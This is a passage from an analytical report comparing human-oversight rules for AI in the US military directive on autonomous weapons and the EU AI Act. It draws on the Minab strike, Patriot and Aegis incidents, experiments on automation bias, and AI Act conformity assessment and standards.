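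But human error in the data does not rule out over-reliance on the software. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not. If so, they may have checked the intelligence less carefully themselves. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. This suggests that such a check was possible, though it does not prove that the software was at fault.

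The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Maven failed to flag the problem, unless the warnings were general or came from a source other than Maven. Better alerts would help if nobody had received a warning, but if officials ignored the warnings, more alerts would probably do little unless the software also blocked approval until someone had rechecked the site.

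The full report might settle this. According to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), the investigation stayed with a military command for months while leaders delayed ordering a standard intelligence review. In September a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. Even a willing investigator may lack the evidence. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*.

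### Three responses to the gap

CSIS wants the directive to treat the software that directs weapons as a weapon system itself. Its proposed definition covers "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that commands one. CSIS argues that this follows the directive's own logic, which is already based on the human's role. A drone that only flies where a central program sends it contributes little to the choice of target, so a review of the drone alone would miss the program, which is the most important part.

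This argument is strong for software that will one day assign targets and launch drones on its own, which CSIS expects soon. It is weaker for Maven as officials describe it. If a person approves every strike, the software does not engage targets "without further intervention", so the new definition would exclude it, as the old one does. CSIS also writes that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would certainly include Maven, but might also include a program that schedules ammunition deliveries. The two wordings differ so much that the department would have to choose between them.

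Classifying Maven as a semi-autonomous system would also achieve less than it seems to, because Maven, like the cruise missile, would need no senior review. Only the directive's general duties would apply. Those would still be useful, since testing Maven with deliberately outdated records might have revealed that it did not flag them. CSIS, however, wants the military to start experimenting with autonomy now, and restraint is not its main aim. It warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture".

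Tan, writing in the online journal Just Security, largely agrees about the problem but wants a smaller change. Tan points out that in the Iran war, AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after anyone aimed a weapon. The company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents combine incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders, and Tan finds it unclear where this would fall under the directive. Tan would keep the existing structure and have the department state which systems belong in which category, depending on how the military uses them. This update would be quicker to write and less likely to cover harmless software. But Tan does not answer the difficult questions of which category a program that recommends targets should go into and what duties should come with it.

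Senator Gallego's letter to Hegseth asks what the department is doing but doesn't propose a definition. Two of its six questions name decision-support systems. One asks how the updated directive will prevent friendly fire caused by their targeting recommendations, and the other asks which staff the department has assigned to deal with the risk they pose to civilians. Gallego also raises the possibility that an adversary could manipulate American systems to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. An enemy might manage this without breaking into a decision-support system, if planting false signals were enough to move a friendly position up its target list.

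Reported staff cuts at least partly answer his question about staff. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. According to the September investigation, Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. If that is right, a wider definition of "weapon system" would not have ensured that such an official was available to review the site.

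A more direct remedy would set requirements for the recommendation. The software could show when someone last verified each target and withhold any target whose last check was too old. A bipartisan House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, but at Minab the outdated database entry could have served as that source.

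### Anthropic and "all lawful purposes"

While the department was deciding how to use AI in targeting, its supplier Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted that AI companies allow use for "all lawful purposes", a phrase that the Federation of American Scientists considers nebulous, according to the University of Georgia's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. When they failed to agree in February, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. It then signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, as Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* recounts.

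The government held that the law limits what the military may do, and that within the law the government decides how to use a tool. A good argument for this is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and an army that bought software from ten suppliers could end up with ten different policies on autonomous weapons. In a related argument, CSIS says the government should own the software that directs its weapons, partly to insulate it from "CEO-level decisions".

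"Lawful" rules out very little here. The law of war applies to every weapon, but no federal statute generally prohibits autonomous ones. Senator Mark Kelly told defence officials that Congress had not yet set a clear statutory framework for AI in lethal operations, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. The more specific limits are in Directive 3000.09, which the department wrote and can change. The department could not have changed a contractual limit alone, but it could turn to another supplier, and did.

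The courts have reached different results on the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

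Both cases were about how the government may treat a supplier, so neither settles how much human judgment a weapon must allow. Anthropic's limit would also have left much of the gap open because it concerned autonomous weapons. A model that helps officers read intelligence and draw up a target list is not an autonomous weapon if a person approves each strike. The company could have won every assurance it wanted on weapons without changing how the military used Claude in Maven.

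### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

The AI Act has a narrower opening for civilian software that stops short of the decision. Under Article 6(3), a system used in one of the sensitive areas listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

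- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting job applications by the post applied for.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as an examiner's unusually low mark, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents in an asylum file.

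The provider can claim the exemption without anyone's permission. It must write down its reasons before selling the system and hand them over if an authority asks. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires it to register the system in an EU database. An authority that disagrees can reclassify the system, and a provider that misclassified it to avoid the requirements faces a fine.

The firmest limit on the exemption is that a system in an Annex III area is always high-risk if it profiles people, even when its task is only preparatory. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, such as her work performance or reliability. The retailer's CV-ranking tool therefore cannot use the exemption. The AI Act is stricter here than the directive, which generally does not cover separate software that ranks targets for an officer to approve.

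Summaries are harder to classify. A program that condenses a 200-page asylum file to two pages for an official seems preparatory, but if it leaves out the medical report that supports the applicant's account of torture, the official may refuse her without knowing the report exists. The provider would have to explain why such a summary does not materially influence the decision. If the program also scored her credibility, the provider could no longer claim the exemption.

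## Automation bias in the two texts and in experiments

An official who decides an asylum case from a two-page machine-written summary can make two kinds of error. If the summary gives the wrong date for the applicant's arrival, she may copy it into her decision even though the police record in the file shows the right one. Psychologists call acting on wrong output an error of commission. She may also miss something the machine did not flag, which is an error of omission. For example, if the summary leaves out the medical report, she may not look for one because nothing prompts her to.

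Both errors can come from automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that people affected by it watch both the system and the task less closely. In severe cases, they follow the machine even when they have evidence that it is wrong. One of the paper's examples involves software that was not AI, a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office that led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran its branches. Those responsible found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had stolen money than that the software was faulty.

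Omissions are usually harder to prevent. An official can check a wrong date in the summary against the file, but to find a report the summary left out, she has to search the whole file, which removes most of the reason for having a summary.

### Why reliable machines make it worse

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Reliance alone is not a bias, because a user should usually follow a system that is right far more often than she is. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors from over-reliance with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

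A reviewer who checks 200 outputs a day will encounter 20 errors a day if one output in ten is wrong, which gives her good reason to stay alert. If one in a thousand is wrong, she will encounter about one error a week. After four days without an error, checking the next output will feel like a waste of time, since nearly every check finds nothing wrong.

People may still be better off with the more accurate system. If 10% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 2% of decisions remain wrong. If 0.1% of outputs are wrong and she catches only 10% of the errors, 0.09% remain wrong. But almost all of that improvement comes from the machine rather than the review, which is awkward for a law that relies on the reviewer to deal with the risks the machine leaves behind. The remaining errors may also fall mostly on one group, such as applicants with unusual careers, so a low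 average error rate can hide a serious fault.

*The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece in Military Times, calls a person whose only function is to approve a machine's actions "a design failure". It argues that nobody can concentrate on a job that consists mostly of doing nothing, and that operators eventually lose the skills they need to supervise the machine. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 offers some support for the point about skills. When ice disrupted the speed readings, the autopilot shut off and the crew stalled the aircraft. Investigators and commentators later asked whether automation had left pilots with too little practice at flying in difficult conditions. But the cockpit had also produced so many alerts at once that the crew could hardly tell what was happening, so lack of skill was probably only part of the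 explanation.

### What Article 14(4)(b) demands

Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The provision applies in particular to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, such as the CV-ranking tool.

The wording requires only awareness, and an overseer can know that people over-rely on machines and still do it herself. The word "remain" suggests that a single training session is not enough. The provision also refers to relying on "output", which fits wrong advice better than missing information. A low rank for a good applicant is clearly an output, but it is less clear whether an alarm that fails to sound has produced one.

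Laux and Ruschemeier believe that this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find little explanation for its inclusion. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, already mentioned the bias. The European Parliament explained the concern more fully in an opinion that cited experiments and warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgement. The preamble to the final Act does not repeat that explanation.

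When a law borrows a term from another field, it can usually define the term for itself. The Act has its own definition of an AI system, which need not match the one computer scientists use. Automation bias is harder to define in law because it is a claim about how people behave, and new research can change that claim. A court deciding whether a provider enabled recruiters to stay aware of the bias would need to know what causes it and what reduces it. Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades but have not settled either question for modern AI.

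Article 14 also names only one of the biases that affect overseers, automation bias. People sometimes reject advice from software even after seeing that it is more accurate than they are, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the choice to name only automation bias may reflect a preference for human autonomy, under which human error is tolerable as long as it does not shift power to the machine. The preference is understandable, but a wrongly rejected applicant loses the job whether the error came from the software or from a recruiter who went against its advice.

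The duty also falls only on the provider, although the deployer controls many of the causes, such as workload. Providers of systems outside the high-risk category have no such duty. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the exemptions in Article 6(3) depend partly on the software not influencing a person's assessment without proper review, although automation bias is a reason to expect that it will. They propose that providers claiming an exemption must first check their systems against Article 14(4)(b). This check would be cheap, and it would make the provider of the asylum summary consider what officials do when the summary leaves something out.

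### Proving that bias caused an error

A provider that violates Article 14 risks a substantial fine. Whether overseers were aware of the danger of automation bias is a question about their state of mind, which courts can establish, as they do with intent in criminal cases. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that if overseers turn out to be biased, this could be evidence that nobody had made them effectively aware of the danger. However, it is difficult to show that they were biased.

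One bad decision is rarely enough to show automation bias. If software wrongly rejects a good applicant and a recruiter approves the rejection, she may have followed the software blindly, or she may have read the CV and reached the same conclusion herself. Psychologists normally detect the bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions. Repeating a company's review process as an experiment after a complaint would be slow and expensive, and there is no accepted standard test for the bias. Even with the Implicit Association Test, the best-known test for unconscious prejudice, it is unsettled whether a person's score predicts how she will act.

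Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who would examine the conditions of the review. An expert might check what the overseers had been told about automation bias and whether time stamps suggest inattention. If a recruiter approved 400 rankings at three seconds each, the expert could say with some confidence that the recruiter had not assessed them.

That would still not prove that bias caused a particular rejection. The applicant might have to show that an attentive recruiter would have reversed it, and attentive recruiters often disagree about applicants. In many of the Act's high-risk areas, there is no established correct answer to check a decision against. Laux and Ruschemeier give legal proceedings as the extreme case, because only another judgment can establish that a judgment was wrong. Over-reliance is easier to prove when a radar operator fires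 at a friendly aircraft, because everyone agrees afterwards what the aircraft was.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main proposal is that the technical standards now being drafted should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence on all the relevant biases. The standards could contain a checklist that psychologists have approved. Testing each oversight arrangement with real users would be better, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system.

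A reference to the research would be better than a list of warnings, but weak by itself. Results from experiments on automation bias conflict enough that a provider could find some that favour the design it has already built. User tests would make this kind of selection harder, and their cost may be less of an obstacle than Laux and Ruschemeier fear. A provider with 300 customers could test one interface on 50 recruiters and spread the cost across all its customers. It could not test each customer's workload, but it could at least report the workload at which its test users stopped noticing errors.

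### What the directive does instead

Directive 3000.09 never uses the term "automation bias", though the US government was aware of the problem. The State Department's Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* notes that the negotiating text in the UN talks on autonomous weapons also refers to the problem.

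The directive's requirements for clear interfaces, trained operators and realistic tests address some causes of automation bias without naming it. In one respect this is more promising than Article 14(4)(b), because the aim is for crews to operate the weapon properly, not just to know about the bias. The military also builds or buys the weapon, trains the crew and writes its procedures, so it cannot blame a separate customer for the working conditions.

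But a service can comply without finding out how often its crews follow a wrong identification. A test can include realistic jamming and decoys even though the operators know that every target is hostile. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certifying military AI before the department awards a contract, so that the military and Congress would know the conditions under which a system is most likely to fail. Certification would be most useful if those conditions included operator fatigue and a long run of correct advice from the system.

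### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis detect incoming aircraft and missiles, track them by radar and guide interceptors to them. Each has a mode in which a person approves the engagement and another in which the system fires by itself unless a person stops it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, as saying the system has "man-in-the-loop (human) override" capabilities.

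In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado with a crew of two and an American F/A-18 with a single pilot, killing all three men. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in the war, so almost one in five hit an ally. (In a third incident, an American fighter mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.) The software had misclassified both aircraft, but in some of the incidents the system was not in automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong identification.

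Kahn and colleagues trace this to how the Army organised the crews' work. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, because a crew has very little time to deal with a ballistic missile. Critics said the training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Crews also had a reason to trust Patriot, because it had been considered a success in the 1991 Gulf War. As a result, they got into the habit of firing early and not questioning the system. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

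The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that a series of human and machine failures together caused the shootdowns. It also criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software as unsuited to the mission. Crews had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but most of what appeared on their screens in 2003 was friendly, because coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties. With so many flights, even a very rare misclassification was likely to occur at least once.

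The Navy put more weight on human decisions. Several qualified sailors on an Aegis ship help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty.

Even so, an Aegis crew made the deadlier mistake in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew, which was fighting Iranian boats and had received warnings of an attack, reported a military aircraft descending towards the ship. The passengers would probably have lived if the crew had relied more on the system.

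Kahn and colleagues use the two systems to argue that an organisation's training and doctrine can make users of similar technology more or less prone to automation bias. The comparison makes this plausible but cannot prove it, because it rests on a few accidents in two different wars. Giving people more say also does not necessarily make them more careful. Under the same 1991 manual, sailors with little time and no friendly signal are to assume that the contact is an enemy.

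Patriot also shows a gap in the directive. As a ground-based system that defends troops against missile attack under an operator's supervision, it would most naturally be exempt from senior review. No senior official would then have to verify that its crews could exercise appropriate judgment, even though crews failed to do so in 2003.

### Experiments with aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished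 its testing and training, and whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those with a moderate background in AI relied on the AI most, changing their answers 25% of the time after its advice, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

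If that is right, an hour of AI training could make some reviewers worse. But the curve includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right, so it shows where people relied on AI most, not where they made the most mistakes. The upper end is also uncertain, because only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Participants also got just over half of the practice rounds right, which is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

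In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI advice against the picture. The survey group switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of all such rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the cadets in 3.9%. For rounds in which the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of about 18% for the survey group and 8% for the cadets.

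The cadets also paid attention to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it was still in training. For the public, the two figures were almost identical. A good reviewer should adjust as the cadets did, relying more on a system that has been thoroughly tested.

Kahn and colleagues take the results as initial evidence that military training can reduce the bias, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets differed from the public in many other ways. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, and most were men. They also took the test three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. Their rate is also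 based on only 20 mistakes. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, has a stake in whether training works, though that does not make the numbers wrong.

The researchers report that cadets and the public failed to follow correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. These figures probably overstate how much people distrusted the AI. The totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include participants who were right from the start and kept their answer. The experiment also did not test omissions, because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice.

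### Experiments with professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people prevent software from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a measure of how well they worked, and decided how much of the profit on a loan to return to the lender. The researchers then used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" AI used neither characteristic.

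In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done at work or repaid a loan.

Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. The generic AI led them to favour men and to discriminate against Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, so their review did not filter out the bias.

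Yet they did not trust either AI much. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Their results also show that the two can be hard to tell apart. A slight influence that always points the same way can change who gets hired, even if recruiters often override the software. A company that takes frequent overrides as proof of good oversight could easily miss this.

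Other professionals have followed AI suggestions much more closely. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

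A 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found a similar effect with a language model. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, they put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, and the others scored 85%. Leading models now make fewer mistakes than the one in the trial, which should improve the average result but may also give doctors less reason to check the advice.

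The result may differ from the hiring experiment's because the kind of task is different. A recruiter has opinions about what makes a good applicant and may see little reason to give them up, whereas a doctor facing a difficult case is looking for an answer. If so, the same warning could help the doctor but harm the recruiter, who already rejects too much good advice, and Article 14(4)(b) does not distinguish between them.

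### Whether warnings help

In the most direct test, *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had people perform simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong advice or failed to report events. Participants who were trained about automation bias and the errors it causes followed wrong advice less often than the others, but they missed just as many of the unreported events.

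This makes sense because someone who knows about the bias can check a suspicious instruction, but she still may not know when to look for a problem nobody has mentioned. A warning in the CV tool's manual might help a recruiter question a weak applicant's place near the top of the list, but it would probably do little to help the recruiter notice the strong applicant in 60th place.

Two-person crews in the experiment made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. This suggests that requiring a second person to check may not reduce such errors. However, the crew members worked together, whereas Article 14(5) requires two people to verify a face match separately.

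More recent experiments give less direct evidence. The Joint Research Centre warned the professionals who used the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and they followed it as readily as the others followed the fair AI. But no group used the generic AI without the warning, so the warning may have had some effect. The doctors in the Pakistan trial had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. This was not enough to prevent automation bias, but the trial cannot show whether it helped because there was no untrained group.

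Warnings during use can fail too. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had ignored several warnings to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars, partly to make these warnings more prominent. Four months later, the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation that covered those changes. People stop noticing a warning that appears all the time, so a provider that marks every output as uncertain may teach its users to ignore the mark.

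Changing the order of work has shown better results. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the machine's. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people liked them least, which gives software companies a reason not to build them. Accountability can also help. In another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

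### Green's objection and the reply

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green uses results like these to argue against oversight rules as a whole. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that promising human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm. The agency can tell critics that a person will catch the mistakes, and it avoids asking whether it should use the algorithm at all. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who approved the result.

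Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for the decision in question and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and decide whether to approve the system.

The best reply is that some reviewers do catch mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Because experienced staff were making real decisions, the result is more relevant to office work than a survey about pictures of aircraft.

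The Allegheny County example does not refute Green, because one well-functioning office does not show that a law can create others. His remedy is also compatible with good review, since the county could have passed his test. His argument about legitimacy is the hardest to answer. The European Commission's own experiment gives him some support. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran it, concluded that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. But the alternative to imperfect review is often no review, and an employer that no longer had to involve a person might let the software reject people on its own.

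The reviewer's knowledge seems to matter most. The hotline staff had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could check a strange score against other information. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of 106 experiments, is consistent with this. It found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

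Separate information is not enough to prevent automation bias, though. The radiologists could see the scans and still followed wrong suggestions. They saw the suggestion while they were forming a view, whereas the cadets had to commit to an answer before any advice appeared and deferred to it much less often. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but Buçinca's results suggest that the order matters. Time also matters, because a Patriot crew facing a missile could not have investigated much even if its training had encouraged it to.

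Reviewers also need to learn whether they were right. In interviews after the hiring and lending experiment, professionals complained that nobody told them how their decisions or the AI's had turned out, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. A lender can easily do this for loans it granted, but it is much harder for loans it refused, because the lender never finds out whether those applicants would have repaid.

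The evidence suggests that the retailer's recruiter, who has two hours for 400 applications, would do better to read 20 chosen at random for six minutes each than to glance at all 400. She would rate those 20 before seeing the software's scores. If she rated several applicants highly whom the software had put near the bottom, she would have a reason to stop the process and investigate. Because she would not have read the other 380, this would protect applicants against a faulty tool much better than against a single mistake.

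## How compliance is checked under the AI Act

An authority must rely mostly on the software firm's and the retailer's own records to find out whether a recruiter read 20 applications carefully or glanced at all 400. The AI Act requires some of these records, including the results of tests a provider runs before sale and the logs a system produces in use. No one yet knows how well these records will work. Article 14 does not apply to hiring tools until December 2027, so no authority has enforced it.

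Some tools may go unchecked even after the high-risk rules start to apply. Under Article 111, those rules generally cover a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

### What the provider tests and writes down

The provider makes the first check. Article 9, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces as amended in July, requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. It must reduce risks through design where it can, add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and consider the likely context of use and its customers' likely knowledge and training. For example, a firm that sells its CV tool to retailers with hundreds of people applying for each job could not reasonably assume that a recruiter will spend ten minutes on each applicant.

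The provider must test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. These tests must ensure that the system meets all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. There is a good argument that the provider therefore needs a metric for oversight too, such as the share of bad rankings that test users notice. But the provider chooses the metric, and could instead measure whether 95% of test users can find the override button. That would show that the button is visible, but not that anyone uses it when the ranking is wrong.

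The results go into the technical documentation, which the provider must prepare before selling the system and keep up to date. Annex IV of the Act lists its contents, which include an assessment of the oversight measures that Article 14 requires and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The provider must keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

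### Who carries out the conformity assessment

The table shows who assesses each kind of system, based on the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 43*. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products.

| System | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- |
| CV ranking, credit scoring and other Annex III uses apart from biometrics | The provider |
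| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Any other biometric system | A notified body that the provider chooses |
| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, if it needs an outside assessment | The market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
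| AI in a product covered by Annex I, such as a lift | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, with Article 14 as part of the assessment |

When the maker of the CV tool assesses itself, it checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation and verifies that its design process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, and does not have to show the documentation to anyone outside the company first.

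Until the relevant standards are complete, the provider of a biometric system, such as one for face recognition, must have an outside body assess it. After that, a provider that applies the standards in full can assess its own system, even if it sells the system to a border agency exempted by law from the two-person check.

An outside assessment also has limits. Notified bodies must be independent of the providers they assess and may not sell them advice, but providers can choose any of them, so each body has a commercial reason to avoid becoming known as the strictest. They also assess the system before the deployer's staff start using it. A notified body could therefore discover that the screen shows the second officer what the first one decided, but not that officers at a particular airport confirm every match without looking.

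The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III systems. In deciding, it must consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. It will have no evidence on how well self-assessment prevents harm until the rules have applied for some time.

A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". An update that removed the CV tool's panel explaining each score would probably count, because it would make the tool harder for recruiters to oversee.

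### The draft standard on human oversight

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, once a reference to the standard is published in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can still argue that the system does not comply, but it must explain why following the standard was not enough. Providers may use other methods, but must then document how those methods achieve compliance.

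The standard on human oversight is unfinished. In December 2025, AESIA expected a single standard to cover logging, transparency and oversight, but the European committee has since given oversight a separate part, prEN 18229-3. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and gave 7 October as the end of the public enquiry. The committee must then address the comments and agree on a final text before the Commission can publish a reference to the standard. For now, following the draft gives a provider no legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

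The draft is more specific than Article 14. Its contents list distinguishes between reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening when an alert sounds, and monitoring continuously. The draft also has clauses on reaction time, overload, and how much risk may remain when a provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer. For remote biometric identification, it covers keeping reviewers independent and technically preventing the use of unreviewed matches.

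The draft also has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias", which goes beyond the awareness that Article 14(4)(b) requires. This clause and the one on awareness together take up less than a page, so the testing clause is unlikely to prescribe a detailed experiment. The clause's effect will depend largely on whether a provider can pass by asking a few recruiters if they had read the warning.

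According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market and is not specific to any sector. A single pass mark for both hiring software and airport cameras would therefore be hard to set, and the standard will do less to change how the retailer organises its recruiters' work.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of possible compliance tests, from simple checklists to methods that require far more resources. If the final standard allows a checklist, a provider that completes it will be legally presumed to comply even if its test users approve almost every bad ranking. If the standards arrive late or "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns", the Commission can write common specifications, which give the same presumption.

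Other parts of the evidence depend on separate standards. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft standard on risk management was finalised in December and went to the Commission before its public enquiry.

### What the logs record and how long they last

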